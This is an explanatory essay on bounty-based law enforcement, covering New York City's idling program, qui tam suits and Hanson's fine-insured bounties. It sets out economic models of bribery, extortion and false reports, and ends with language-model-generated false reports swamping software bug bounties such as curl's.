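# How bounty-based enforcement fails, and whether it could govern advanced AI

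## What is bounty-based enforcement?

Bounty-based enforcement means paying private people to report violations of a rule, usually out of the money the violator has to pay. Legislatures in England, and later in the United States, have used it since the fourteenth century (Beck 2026, *Qui Tam Legislation and Article II*), although it is much less common now.

A current program in New York City shows the parts of bounty-based enforcement. A resident can film a delivery truck idling at the curb, send the video to the city's Department of Environmental Protection and collect a share of the fine. The *rule* is that a truck or bus may not idle for longer than three minutes, or one minute beside a school or park. The *hunter* is the resident, though the term covers anyone who reports a violation for payment, including an employee of the violator or a computer program. The *target* is the company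 that runs the truck, whether or not it is guilty. The *adjudicator*, who decides whether the report is true, is a city tribunal, the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings. A company that loses there owes a *fine* of between $350 and $2,000, according to McGill (2025), in *New York City residents get paid to report polluting commercial vehicles*. The hunter receives a *bounty*, the payment for a report that leads to a finding of guilt. Under the *New York City Administrative Code*, the bounty is 25 percent of the money collected if the city brings the case, and 50 percent if the hunter prosecutes at their own expense. A $350 fine therefore earns the hunter $87.50 or $175.

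The program depends heavily on its evidence rules, which NYC DEP sets out in *Citizens Air Complaint Program*. The video must carry a time and date stamp and show at least three minutes and one second of idling (or one minute and one second near a school or park). It must also capture the license plate, the company's name, and either the sound of the engine or a visible exhaust plume. At least two people review each submission. A hunter who makes a false statement commits a misdemeanor. The city pays only for information it did not already have, and only after the company has paid.

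New Yorkers filed 62,680 idling complaints between January and late May 2026, according to the City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026). Meyer's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the tribunal finds the accused company guilty 90 percent of the time. The rate is probably high in large part because a few minutes of video settle most of what the parties could dispute about idling. Collecting the fines is harder. Meyer describes an analysis by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, which found that companies had rescheduled 19 percent of the hearings listed for one month in summer 2026. One shuttle-bus operator had paid only two of the 84 violations for which the tribunal found it guilty. A hunter whose report led to one of the other 82 has not yet been paid for it.

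### Why a state would pay for reports

Idling is visible from the sidewalk, but many offenses are not, and the people who know about them often work for the offender. Jonathan Stevens, a former attorney for Vermont's environmental agency, accused the agency of submitting false claims to the federal government to get more grant money than it was due, according to Oyez, an archive of U.S. Supreme Court cases. A federal auditor reading the claims would have had to guess that something was wrong. An insider already has the information but may lose a job or a career by disclosing it, and a bounty can make disclosure worth the risk.

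The other reason is that state inspectors on a fixed salary have little reward for effort, since they earn the same whether or not they find violations. They can also take bribes to keep quiet about violations. If a violation carries a $10,000 fine and the inspector gains nothing from a conviction, a $1,000 bribe leaves the inspector $1,000 richer and saves the violator $9,000.

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler based their case for private enforcement mainly on the problem of bribery. Their article *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) proposed that private individuals and firms should investigate violations, catch the violators and take them to court. Under the terms described in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974), a successful enforcer keeps the entire fine, and an unsuccessful one must reimburse the defendant's legal expenses.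 If several enforcers pursue the same violator, the first to obtain a conviction receives the fine.

Letting the enforcer keep the whole fine removes the incentive for bribery, because an enforcer who can collect $10,000 in court will not accept less to stay silent, and a violator facing a $10,000 fine will not offer more. Reimbursement makes a weak accusation expensive to bring, but it does less to stop a false but convincing one. Landes and Posner argued that the scheme would produce too much enforcement, and also pointed out that it was less novel than it looked. For centuries England had no public prosecutors. Parliament and town authorities paid bounties for convictions, and where the penalty was a fine, the Crown and the enforcer divided it. England gradually abandoned this system during the nineteenth century.

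One branch of the tradition survives in American law as the *qui tam* action, a lawsuit that a private person brings on the state's behalf in return for part of whatever it recovers. The name shortens a Latin phrase for someone who sues both for the king and for himself, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). The main surviving example is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against Civil War profiteers. As LSU Law explains in *The United States Supreme Court rules on the qui tam laws*, the private plaintiff files the suit under seal and sends a copy to the Justice Department, which can review the case before the defendant learns of it. Stevens sued under this act, and the Court relied on the long history of qui tam suits to reject the argument that an uninjured plaintiff has no right to bring one.

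### The fine-insured bounty

Paying bounties out of fines works only if the target can pay and does pay. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a system that addresses this problem, the *fine-insured bounty*, which would cover all of criminal law. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, his main statement of the proposal, begins by objecting that police and prosecutors work for one organization, can coordinate to protect each other, and can quietly decline to pursue whole classes of crime. Under the proposal, the state would still decide which acts are crimes, whether an accusation is true, and how much effort each crime deserves. Private parties would take over detection, prosecution and punishment.

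The design begins by requiring everyone to hold insurance that covers legal liability up to a high maximum, at least a few million dollars, much as drivers must already insure against accidents. Most people could not pay a fine large enough to deter a serious crime, but an insurer can. Insurance also puts a party with money on both sides of every case, so neither side can win by threatening to outspend the other. Because the insurer pays if the client does not, it has a motive to supervise the client. In a shorter summary called *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that clients might accept curfews, ankle bracelets or access to their email in return for lower premiums. They might also agree to share liability with friends, so that all of them suffer if one is guilty.

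A reader's comment beneath that summary points out that an insurer loses money when a court convicts its client, not when the client commits a crime, so it could profit by helping clients leave no evidence. Hanson's answer is to set higher fines for clients who choose more privacy, payable if a hunter succeeds anyway. If private records halve the chance of catching an offender, the fine should double. Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, sketch a way to estimate that chance. About once every ten years, one randomly chosen region would drop to the lowest level of privacy, and prediction markets would estimate how much more crime would come to light there than elsewhere. This is an elaborate way to produce one estimate, and any error in it would make the fines wrong too.

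The official penalty for nearly every offense would be a cash fine. Hanson regards prison as a very wasteful punishment, and a fine leaves the insurer and client free to find the cheapest way of preventing a crime. They could even agree in advance on prison or exile as the client's private punishment, but the official penalty would still be the fine. The exception is going without insurance, which the state would have to punish severely by other means because nobody guarantees an uninsured offender's debts. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine at the social harm of the crime divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the costs of enforcement. If a crime does $1,000 of harm and leads to a conviction one time in four, the fine is $4,000 plus those costs. Leaving the costs aside, a person considering the crime would expect to pay $1,000 on average, which equals the harm. Fines could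 also rise with wealth, so that rich people could not buy permission to offend.

Bounty-based enforcement replaces the police with competing bounty hunters. Anyone may gather evidence, and the state pays the bounty to the first person to convince a court. Competition is meant to stop enforcers from keeping quiet about each other's misconduct, because hunters can earn money by catching other hunters who break the law. *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* concedes that hunters have taken money from guilty people to do a bad job at trial. Hanson replies that police have done the same and can conceal it better. He knows of no evidence that police do such things less often, so it remains unclear which group is worse. The plan has only familiar protections against hunters who invent evidence: courts should stay skeptical, and faking evidence should be a serious crime.

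The last element is setting the fine and the bounty separately. Under Becker and Stigler's proposal, one amount serves as both. *Self Set Legal Liability* explains that in Hanson's design, the fine determines how hard people and their insurers try to avoid causing harm, while the bounty determines how hard hunters look for whoever caused it. A destructive crime committed in front of witnesses might call for a large fine and a small bounty. Secret dumping of waste might need a large bounty too, because finding the culprit takes work. Hanson also suggests a bounty that grows with the time since the crime. Hunters would then take easy cases early for small bounties, and the bounty for a hard case would rise until someone found it worth pursuing.

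Hanson acknowledges that setting the bounty and the fine separately creates a danger. If the bounty is much larger than the fine, hunters can profit from crimes that would not otherwise have happened. If the fine is much larger than the bounty and any compensation to victims, the government profits from crime, and hunters and insurers have room for private deals. Hanson therefore proposes keeping the two amounts close together, which limits how far the state can safely adjust one without the other. New York City's legislators have been debating the same two amounts on a smaller scale. In early 2026, the bill NYC Council *Introduction 11* (2026) proposed higher idling fines, and NYC Council *Introduction 561* (2026) proposed adjusting the reward rates and writing a code of conduct for people who film idling vehicles.

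### Designing for self-interest

Choosing such numbers is a problem in *mechanism design*, the part of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules to produce it. The designer decides who may act, what they may do and what each outcome pays, and expects each party to do whatever pays it best without being ordered to. For example, a government cannot see how hard a hunter is working, but it can count convictions. *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) therefore models a government that pays for each offender successfully prosecuted and sets the payment to get the effort it wants.

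Rules are *incentive compatible* when each party, acting alone, gains most by doing what the designer intended. In a bounty scheme, the hunter should gain most by reporting only real violations, and the target should gain most by obeying the rule. If the bounty is $250, and a false report costs $20 to fabricate and fools the adjudicator one time in ten, the hunter expects to receive $25 and make a $5 profit. A $100 penalty for each false report that fails turns that profit into an expected loss of $85.

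A scheme can pass this test for each party separately and still fail when two of them cooperate. A scheme is *collusion-proof* if no group of parties can do better through a private arrangement than by following the rules. Judging by its figures alone, the New York program is not collusion-proof. When the city prosecutes, a $350 fine produces an $87.50 bounty, so the company and the person filming would both be better off if the company secretly paid that person any amount between the two. If F is the fine and B is the bounty, they have F − B to share, which is $262.50 in this case.

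In Garoupa and Klerman's analysis, a bribe can benefit both the hunter and the offender when the bounty, B, is below the penalty, F. When B equals F, no bribe can benefit both, and they call the arrangement "corruption-proof." When B is above F, a hunter can gain by paying someone to break the law. England accidentally created this incentive in 1744, when a statute offered ten shillings to anyone who brought a beggar before a magistrate. The beggar's penalty was a few days in a house of correction, which beggars seem to have minded less than losing a few shillings. Hunters paid them to beg, turned them in and shared the reward.

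Setting the bounty B equal to the fine F leaves no room for a bribe, but it lets an offender avoid any net penalty by filing the first report against itself and collecting as much as it pays. *Fine Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, which proposes such bounties against AI development, observes that people who turned themselves in would be paying themselves. The campaign site Extinction Bounties, in *What About Turning Yourself In?*, adds that self-reporting is most attractive to offenders who can see that hunters are about to expose them. A bounty below the fine makes self-reporting costly again, but it also restores the room for a bribe.

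The table sets out the four ways in which a bounty scheme can fail.

| Failure | How it works | Who gains | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | A hunter reports an innocent target on false evidence (*framing*), or takes money for not doing so (*extortion*). | The hunter | The innocent target, and honest hunters whose reports become harder to believe |
| Created offenses | A hunter induces someone to commit a real offense in order to report it (*entrapment*). | The hunter | The person induced, and anyone the offense injures |
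| Private deals | A guilty target pays a hunter not to report, or the two stage a harmless case and split the bounty (*collusion*). | The hunter and the target | Future victims of offenses that go unpunished, and the state, which loses a fine or pays for a staged case |
| Strategic self-reporting | An offender reports its own offense, directly or through a confederate, because that is cheaper than waiting for a hunter or even pays a profit. | The offender and any confederate | Hunters who had been investigating, and the public if the reduced penalty no longer deters |

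## Can one bounty deter both bribery and framing?

Paying hunters the whole fine gives them no reason to take a bribe instead, but then the state cannot raise the fine without raising the reward for hunting. Landes and Posner based their objection to Becker and Stigler's plan on this link.

### Why high fines produce too much enforcement

A state with its own police can save money by combining high fines with rare detection. If an offense carries a $10,000 fine and the police catch one offender in ten, offenders pay $1,000 on average. If the state raises the fine to $100,000 and catches one offender in a hundred, the average is still $1,000, but the state needs far fewer police. This argument comes from Becker's earlier work on crime, and it holds as long as offenders can pay the higher fine and care only about the average.

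Private hunters undo this saving. When the fine rises to $100,000, each conviction is worth $100,000 to them. Landes and Posner treat hunting as a competitive industry that anyone may enter, so new hunters arrive until the average cost of a conviction equals the fine. If the fine rises tenfold, hunters end up spending ten times as much per conviction. That extra effort raises the chance of catching any given offender, when the state wanted to lower it. The total number of convictions may still fall, because the higher fine deters many people from offending.

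The same competition makes hunters duplicate each other's work. Landes and Posner compare offenders to fish in a lake open to anyone, where no firm considers that its own catch leaves fewer fish for the others. A firm with a monopoly on hunting would hunt less, since it would notice that more enforcement today means fewer offenders to catch tomorrow. But even the monopolist would enforce more than an ideal public agency.

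Private hunters also have no reason to overlook harmless violations. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so most laws forbid some conduct that nobody meant to punish. Police officers let minor traffic violations go, and building inspectors ignore parts of the code that would stop construction altogether if enforced. A hunter takes any case that pays. In New York, a driver who idles for three minutes and five seconds is worth as much to the person filming as one who idles for an hour, if the fine is the same. Landes and Posner noted that they had compared private hunters with an ideal public agency. Real agencies are worse, so the comparison does not show that police do better than hunters.

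An obvious remedy is to pay hunters less than the fine. When Landes and Posner wrote, the U.S. government paid tax informers at most 10 percent of the extra tax it collected, and they interpreted this low limit as a way to keep the informing business small. But a reward well below the fine again leaves room for a bribe larger than the reward and smaller than the fine. Landes and Posner thought bribery was less of a danger where any hunter may bring the case, because bribing one hunter does not stop the others unless that hunter holds all the evidence. They also expected little framing, because proving a false accusation usually costs more than proving a true one, which would normally make framing a poor investment. That is plausible for a murder trial, but much less so for offenses that a court will find proven on one person's word.

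### How corruption weakens deterrence

In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) model bribery, extortion and framing together and ask how large a reward the state should pay enforcers. Their enforcers are public employees such as police officers and building inspectors, but a private hunter who can take a bribe or invent an offense faces the same choices.

They measure deterrence by the *critical gain*, the profit above which a person would choose to offend. In their main example, the fine is $10,000 and hunters detect 11 percent of offenders. If no hunter is corrupt, the critical gain equals the expected fine, 0.11 × $10,000 = $1,100.

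Now suppose that hunters take bribes. An offender who has met a hunter can avoid a $10,000 fine by keeping the case out of court, and the two bargain over that saving. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the hunter gets 70 percent of it. The offender therefore pays a $7,000 bribe instead of the fine, and the expected cost of offending falls to 0.11 × $7,000, or $770.

Extortion reduces deterrence further by making it costly to obey the law. In the example, an innocent person has a 3.3 percent chance of being in a position where a hunter could frame them. They too will pay $7,000 to avoid a $10,000 fine, so their expected loss is $231. Offending now costs only $770 − $231 = $539 more than obeying the law, so the critical gain falls to $539. Actual framing works the same way, except that the innocent person pays the full fine instead of a smaller sum to the hunter.

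The general formula is

critical gain = (1 − θ) × p × λ × f

where f is the fine, p is the chance of detecting an offender, and λ is the hunter's share of the saving. The remaining symbol, θ, is the chance that a hunter could frame an innocent person, divided by p. Here it is 0.3. The example also assumes that people's possible gains from offending are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. The fall in the critical gain from $1,100 to $539 therefore raises the share of people who offend from 45 percent to 73 percent.

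### The two thresholds

The state can respond by fining corrupt hunters and the offenders who bribe them, and by paying hunters a reward for each report. The calculation uses seven quantities. In the subscripts, E stands for the enforcer (the hunter), O for the offender, B for bribery and F for framing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | Fine for the original offense | $10,000 |
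| r | Reward to the hunter for a report | To be chosen |
| q_F | Chance that the state discovers a framing | 0.2 |
| f_EF | Fine on a hunter for framing | $10,000 |
| q_B | Chance that the state discovers a bribe | 0.1 |
| f_OB | Fine on an offender for paying a bribe | $10,000 |
| f_EB | Fine on a hunter for taking a bribe | $10,000 |

A hunter who frames someone keeps the reward if the state does not find out, which happens with probability 1 − q_F. If the state does find out, the hunter returns the reward and pays f_EF. Framing therefore pays when (1 − q_F) × r is greater than q_F × f_EF. Dividing both sides by 1 − q_F gives the highest reward that still deters framing:

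r_F = q_F × f_EF / (1 − q_F)

In the example, r_F is 0.2 × $10,000 / 0.8, or $2,500.

As in the New York example, a bribe saves the hunter and the offender together the fine minus the reward, f − r. Now they also risk the expected fines for bribery, q_B × (f_OB + f_EB), and they will make the deal when those expected fines are smaller than f − r. The lowest reward that deters bribery is therefore

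r_B = f − q_B × (f_OB + f_EB)

In the example, r_B is $10,000 − 0.1 × $20,000, or $8,000.

No single reward can deter both framing and bribery, because deterring framing requires a reward of at most $2,500 and deterring bribery requires at least $8,000. The next table shows three possible rewards. Its critical gains are calculated with Polinsky and Shavell's formulas, using the same 11 percent detection rate, bargaining power and risk of framing as before.

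| Reward | Hunter's expected profit from framing | Joint profit from a bribe | Critical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $0 | $5,500 | $919 |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $796 |
| $8,000 | $4,400 | $0 | $872 |

The $5,000 compromise permits both abuses and deters the fewest offenders. As soon as the reward passes $2,500, hunters can credibly threaten innocent people, and the critical gain drops from $919 to about $734. Raising the reward further slowly improves deterrence, because it raises the bribes that guilty people pay by more than it raises the average cost of extortion to innocent people. At $8,000 bribery stops, and any further increase only makes extortion more expensive. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward is always at one of the two thresholds.

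The better threshold depends on facts that a legislator would struggle to measure. When Polinsky and Shavell let the state choose how much to spend on detecting corruption, the best reward in their main example was $638, which prevents framing but tolerates bribery. They then made opportunities for framing rarer and cut the hunter's share of the saving from 70 to 30 percent, which makes bribes smaller and therefore more damaging to deterrence. The best reward rose to $9,600, which prevents bribery but tolerates extortion.

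The state can try to close the gap by detecting more corruption. If it changes nothing else in the example, it must raise q_F, the share of framings it discovers after accepting and paying for the false reports, from 0.2 to about 0.44 before r_F reaches $8,000. Doubling the detection of bribes to 0.2 would lower r_B to $6,000, but the state would still need to raise q_F to 0.375.

Raising the fine for framing looks cheaper, but a hunter cannot pay more than they own. If the hunter in the example has only $1,000, r_F falls to $250 and r_B rises to $8,900. Polinsky and Shavell suggest paying public enforcers higher salaries so that they lose more if the state dismisses them, but a freelance hunter has no salary. Hanson's insurance requirement would let courts impose very large fines on hunters too. With a $1 million fine for framing, a 1 percent chance of discovery would deter framing at any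 reward up to about $10,100, which is more than the fine for the original offense. But an honest hunter would face the same fine if a court mistook a true report for a false one.

### Should the state punish extortion?

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should impose the highest possible fines for bribery and framing but should not punish extortion. This result, which they call surprising, follows from what the hunter would do if extortion were punished.

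With the $8,000 reward from the table, a hunter who frames an innocent person expects to make $4,400. The victim expects to lose $8,000, because there is an 80 percent chance that the $10,000 fine will stand. Both would prefer a private payment between those amounts, and with the hunter's bargaining power at 70 percent, it comes to $6,920. If the state punishes this extortion heavily enough to stop it, framing is still profitable, so the hunter files the false report and the victim's expected loss rises to $8,000. A lighter punishment also leaves the victim worse off. If extortion carries an expected fine of $1,000, the hunter passes part of that cost on by demanding more, and the victim pays $7,220.

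The conclusion rests on two assumptions that Polinsky and Shavell themselves question. One is that hunters need no effort to create opportunities to frame people. If it does take effort, punishing extortion makes that effort less profitable, so hunters will threaten fewer innocent people.

The other assumption is that victims know whether the hunter would carry out the threat. But some hunters may be bluffing, perhaps because they are more likely to get caught if they file a false report. Punishing extortion would stop these hunters completely, since they would never have framed anyone. The benefit to their victims could outweigh the harm to people whom other hunters would now frame, especially if those people had already been paying hunters nearly as much as they would lose by being framed.

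Neither assumption fits bounty hunters well. A police officer on patrol may happen upon a chance to frame someone, but a freelance hunter chooses whom to pursue and must assemble a case. The target usually does not know the hunter and cannot tell a bluff from a real threat. The case for punishing extortion is therefore stronger in a bounty program than the model suggests, although the program should still make framing unprofitable first, because a hunter who cannot profit from framing cannot credibly threaten it.

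### Evidence that can and cannot be forged

Polinsky and Shavell take the chance of framing as given. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, instead look at what a corrupt inspector can do to the evidence. Economists call evidence *hard* if a person can hide it but not forge it, and *soft* if a person can forge it too. A blood sample that shows a driver was drunk is hard evidence for a police officer acting alone, who can ignore it but cannot easily produce a clean one. It is soft evidence for the officer and driver acting together, because the driver can help the officer substitute another sample.

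The model has an employer, a worker and an inspector. The worker either works or shirks. Good results prove that the worker worked, but bad results can happen whether the worker worked or shirked. When results are bad, the employer sends the inspector, who finds proof of work, proof of shirking, or nothing conclusive. Extortion here means threatening to hide proof that the worker worked. The employer has no honest outside investigator who could catch the inspector lying.

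Suppose the worker receives $100 if the inspector reports proof of work. When the inspector has found nothing, the two can forge the proof and split the $100. The employer could prevent this bribery by paying the inspector $100 for reporting that the search found nothing. But then an inspector who does have proof can earn $100 by hiding it, and can use that threat to extort money from a worker who has done nothing wrong.

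The employer can stop both abuses only by paying the worker the same amount for an inconclusive search as for proof of work. This is expensive because shirkers whom the inspector fails to catch also get paid. Khalil and colleagues show that tolerating the bribe is usually cheaper. If proof of work earns $100 and the inspector takes $40 to forge it, the worker keeps $60 after an inconclusive search but the full $100 when the proof is real. Shirkers never have real proof, so the bribe falls more heavily on them. Extortion instead takes money from people who worked, so the employer should never allow it.

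How much the employer gains by tolerating bribery depends on who sets the price of the bribe. A worker with all the bargaining power would pay almost nothing for the forged proof, so the bribe would not punish shirking. An inspector with all the bargaining power would take the entire $100, and the employer would do as well as if it could prevent extortion for free.

This ranking conflicts with Polinsky and Shavell's second example, in which the state stops bribery and tolerates extortion. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, hunters rarely get the chance to frame anyone, so extortion does little damage, and the state has honest investigators who can uncover corruption. The model by Khalil and colleagues has no such investigators, and its inspector can extort money whenever a search turns up proof of good work. A bounty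 program with functioning courts is closer to Polinsky and Shavell's setting. The warning from Khalil and colleagues applies more to a program in which one hunter controls the evidence that would clear the target.

When the inspector and the worker can't forge evidence, even together, deterring bribery no longer conflicts with deterring framing. An inspector who finds nothing can only report finding nothing, so the employer need not pay for that report, and hiding proof of work earns the inspector nothing. Khalil and colleagues therefore recommend investing in evidence that is hard to fake, such as photographs from speed cameras. They also note that an honest appeals process could deter both bribery and framing if it imposed large enough penalties on inspectors.

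Evidence that nobody can forge does not prevent bribery, because a hunter can still take money to delete a video. But it makes framing very difficult, so the state can raise the reward toward the full fine without exposing innocent people to false claims. This is probably the most useful result in this literature for a bounty program. New York's strict rules for idling videos, for example, would support a larger bounty than rules that accepted a hunter's written statement.

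### Changing more than the bounty

Later economists have looked for a second tool to use alongside the reward in controlling bribery and extortion. In *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, Mishra and Mookherjee propose adjusting the fines. They consider inspectors who measure pollution and keep the whole fine, which tempts them to exaggerate. A firm can appeal at a cost L, which it gets back if it wins, and it wins with probability x. An inspector can therefore extort up to L × (1 − x) / x before the firm would rather appeal. If an appeal costs $500 and succeeds half the time, the inspector can extort up to $500.

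Every inspected firm pays this $500 on top of its correct fine, however much it pollutes. The state can therefore lower every fine by $500, so that each firm pays what the state intended in total. A firm that would owe nothing receives a $500 subsidy, which the inspector then extorts. The state recovers its money by lowering inspectors' salaries. This works in theory, but it leaves the extortion in place and requires the state to know how much appeals cost and how often they succeed. A state that used freelance hunters would have no salaries to cut, so it would have to charge them for the right to hunt, and many could not afford the fee.

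Angelucci and Russo (2017), in *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports*, change what triggers the reward. In their model, a business needs a permit, and an official checks whether it has followed the rules. Before the official decides, the business may tell the government that it has broken the rules. The government then refuses the permit, gives the official a bonus, and may pay the business a small amount for its honesty. If the business reports nothing, the official receives the same pay for granting the permit as for refusing it.

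An official cannot profit from threatening an honest business under this scheme. If the business refuses to pay and reports nothing, the official gains nothing by denying the permit and risks a penalty. Bribery fails as well, because the bonus is larger than any bribe the business would offer. A business that has broken the rules and cannot bribe the official may as well admit it. The government does not need to verify the admission, but it must pay for the bonuses. Angelucci and Russo therefore recommend the scheme only where that cost is small compared with the harm the scheme prevents.

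## When does it pay to file a false report?

In setting their threshold for framing, Polinsky and Shavell assume that a false report succeeds unless the state later uncovers the fraud. Real courts reject many false reports at trial, but not all, and they also reject some true ones. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, allow for both kinds of mistake and ask what penalty for a failed report would deter hunters from lying. The *European Journal of Law and Economics* published the paper in 2021.

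### The odds of winning

In the model, a firm decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what it does, then files a report or stays silent. Every report leads to a trial. If the court convicts, the firm pays a fine F and the employee receives a reward R. If the court acquits, the employee pays a penalty f. (In Polinsky and Shavell's model, f was the fine on the offender.) An employee who stays silent neither gains nor loses anything.

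Call the chance that the court convicts an innocent firm α, and the chance that it acquits a guilty one β. The model assumes that both are below one half. An employee who reports a guilty firm wins R with probability 1 − β and loses f with probability β. A true report therefore pays when (1 − β) × R is greater than β × f, which is the same as

f/R < (1 − β)/β

An employee who reports an innocent firm wins with probability α and loses with probability 1 − α. A false report stops paying when

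f/R ≥ α/(1 − α)

Employees report guilty firms and leave innocent ones alone when both conditions hold:

α/(1 − α) ≤ f/R < (1 − β)/β

The left side is the odds of winning a false case, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The right side is the odds of winning a true case.

Suppose the court convicts 5 percent of innocent firms and acquits 30 percent of guilty ones, and the reward for a conviction is $10 million. The odds of winning a false case are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, so the penalty for a failed report must be at least $10 million / 19, or about $0.53 million, to make lying unprofitable. At that penalty, a liar's expected gain and expected loss are both $500,000. The odds of winning a true case are 0.7/0.3, so honest employees keep reporting until the penalty reaches about $23.3 million.

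A hunter who forges documents may have a better than 5 percent chance of securing a wrongful conviction. If good forgeries raise that chance to 20 percent, the odds become 1 to 4 and the penalty must be at least $2.5 million.

A legislator who cannot measure these chances could set the penalty equal to the reward. Because each mistake happens less than half the time, the odds of winning are below 1 for a false case and above 1 for a true one, so f/R = 1 always lies between them. Buccirossi and colleagues derive this rule assuming that people care only about average results. In the example, an honest employee would gain $4 million on average but would have a 30 percent chance of losing $10 million, a bet few people would accept. A practical penalty therefore has to be much closer to the lower limit, and to set it there the legislator needs to know how often forgeries succeed.

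The employee's choice determines how well the law deters the firm. Suppose the fine is $50 million. If employees report only guilty firms, a firm that offends expects to pay 0.7 × $50 million = $35 million, and a firm that obeys pays nothing. If they also report innocent firms, and their forgeries succeed 20 percent of the time, a firm that obeys expects to pay $10 million, so offending costs only $25 million more than obeying. If employees never report, the firm always offends, because the model includes no other way to detect the offense. Silence therefore weakens deterrence more than false reports do, although this comparison ignores the injustice to innocent firms.

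### When the penalty is more than the hunter owns

The next table applies the same formula to a hunter who can pay at most $200,000.

| Chance that a false report wins | Lowest penalty that deters it when the reward is $10 million | Largest reward for which a $200,000 penalty is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101,000 | $19.8 million |
| 5% | $526,000 | $3.8 million |
| 20% | $2.5 million | $800,000 |
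| 40% | $6.7 million | $300,000 |

Many programs pay a percentage of what the state recovers, so the reward grows with the size of the case, while the most a fine can take is still limited by the hunter's wealth. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that such programs need criminal penalties for fabricated reports. Their model treats a prison term as the amount of money that would be equally unpleasant to lose. They suggest that Europe's milder penalties for false reports may help explain why European officials distrust whistleblower rewards.

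A criminal penalty requires a second trial to decide whether the hunter lied, which helps honest hunters who lost the first case. Suppose the second court convicts 60 percent of liars and 5 percent of honest hunters. A forger who wins 20 percent of the time now has a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent chance of paying the penalty, so to deter him equally the penalty must rise from $2.5 million to about $4.2 million. But an honest hunter's chance of paying it falls from 30 percent to 1.5 percent, and the average cost falls from $750,000 to about $62,500.

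### Retaliation and stricter proof

Employers can punish whistleblowers in ways that courts rarely detect, such as delaying promotions or warning other firms not to hire them. Let P be what the employee loses from this retaliation, whether or not the court convicts. An honest report now pays only if (1 − β) × R − β × f is greater than P.

A senior manager who reports would lose $5 million in future earnings. With a 70% chance of a $10 million reward and a 30% chance of a $2.5 million penalty, the manager's expected gain is $7 million − $0.75 million − $5 million = $1.25 million. Even without a penalty, the reward would have to exceed $5 million / 0.7, or about $7.1 million, for the manager to report. The simple rule becomes R = f + 2P, where f is the penalty and P is the lost earnings, which gives a reward of $12.5 million for a $2.5 million penalty.

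Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties on liars. Their formulas support tougher penalties only for some liars. An employee who files a false report suffers retaliation too. If he would lose $5 million in earnings for a 20 percent chance of winning $10 million, an expected gain of $2 million, he needs no further deterrent. A competitor or a stranger has no job at the firm to lose. When the state raises the reward to $12.5 million to compensate insiders, it offers outsiders the same amount, and the penalty needed to deter them rises to about $3.1 million.

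The court could instead demand stronger proof. This lowers the chance of convicting the innocent but raises the chance of acquitting the guilty. Suppose a stricter standard halves the forger's chance of winning, from 20 to 10 percent, and raises wrongful acquittals from 30 to 45 percent. With the reward back at $10 million, the penalty needed to deter the forger falls from $2.5 million to $1.1 million. Even then, the manager facing retaliation only breaks even, because the expected reward of $5.5 million is offset by $0.5 million in expected penalties and $5 million in losses from retaliation. If the penalty stays at $2.5 million, the manager expects to lose $625,000 and keeps quiet.

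Judges may tighten the standard on their own when they know that a witness stands to gain from a conviction. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, antitrust officials at the U.S. Justice Department seem to have opposed rewards for reporting cartels partly because they expected this. A larger reward can thus make the witness's report less persuasive. More accurate courts avoid this conflict because they make both mistakes less often, so a wider range of penalties works. Buccirossi and colleagues advise against reward programs in countries where courts are inaccurate and whistleblowers have little protection.

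In an earlier model, the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati (2016) examined how large the reward should be when reporting has a personal cost and the reward may also attract false reports. As Buccirossi and colleagues summarize it, the best reward rises with the personal cost over part of the range and falls over another part. The risk of a false report has a similar effect. A likely explanation is that the state should at first pay more to overcome a higher personal cost, but beyond some point a reward large enough to persuade insiders would attract too many liars, so the state does better by paying less and relying on police. Givati also finds that rewarding whistleblowers works better than policing when the risk of false reports is small enough. Courts in his model cannot punish liars, so the state limits false reports mainly through the size of the reward.

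### When checking capacity runs out

Buccirossi and colleagues assume that every report gets a trial, but a real agency can examine only a limited number. Suppose it can examine 100 reports a year and receives 100. Hunters then send in another 900 worthless reports, which the agency cannot tell from the rest without examining them. Each report now has a 10 percent chance of being examined. The expected fine for a guilty firm falls from $35 million to $3.5 million, even if the agency rejects every worthless report it examines.

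Worthless reports can also deter honest people from reporting. For the manager in the example with the $10 million reward and the $2.5 million penalty, a trial is worth $6.25 million on average, and retaliation costs $5 million. If the employer retaliates whether or not the agency examines the report, reporting pays only if the chance of a trial is above 80 percent. Adding 25 worthless reports to the original 100 lowers that chance to 80 percent, so the manager no longer gains by coming forward.

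Agencies do not choose reports at random, and they can quickly discard the obviously bad ones. Writing a convincing report also used to take effort, which gave agencies some protection. A language model can now write one in seconds, and this has already disrupted a large system of private bounties.

### What happened to bug bounties

A software *bug bounty* is a payment to an outsider who reports a security flaw. Unlike in law enforcement, nobody has broken a rule or pays a fine, and the software's maintainers decide whether the report is correct. But the hunter faces the same choice about whether to send a report that is probably wrong, and most bounty programs charge nothing for wrong reports. In the notation above, f is zero, so a report that takes no effort is worth sending even if it has only a tiny chance of success.

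The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder described its problem with false reports in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg 2025). Between 2019 and July 2025, curl's bounty paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. If each report takes a dollar's worth of effort, filing them is profitable when more than one in 1,100 succeeds.

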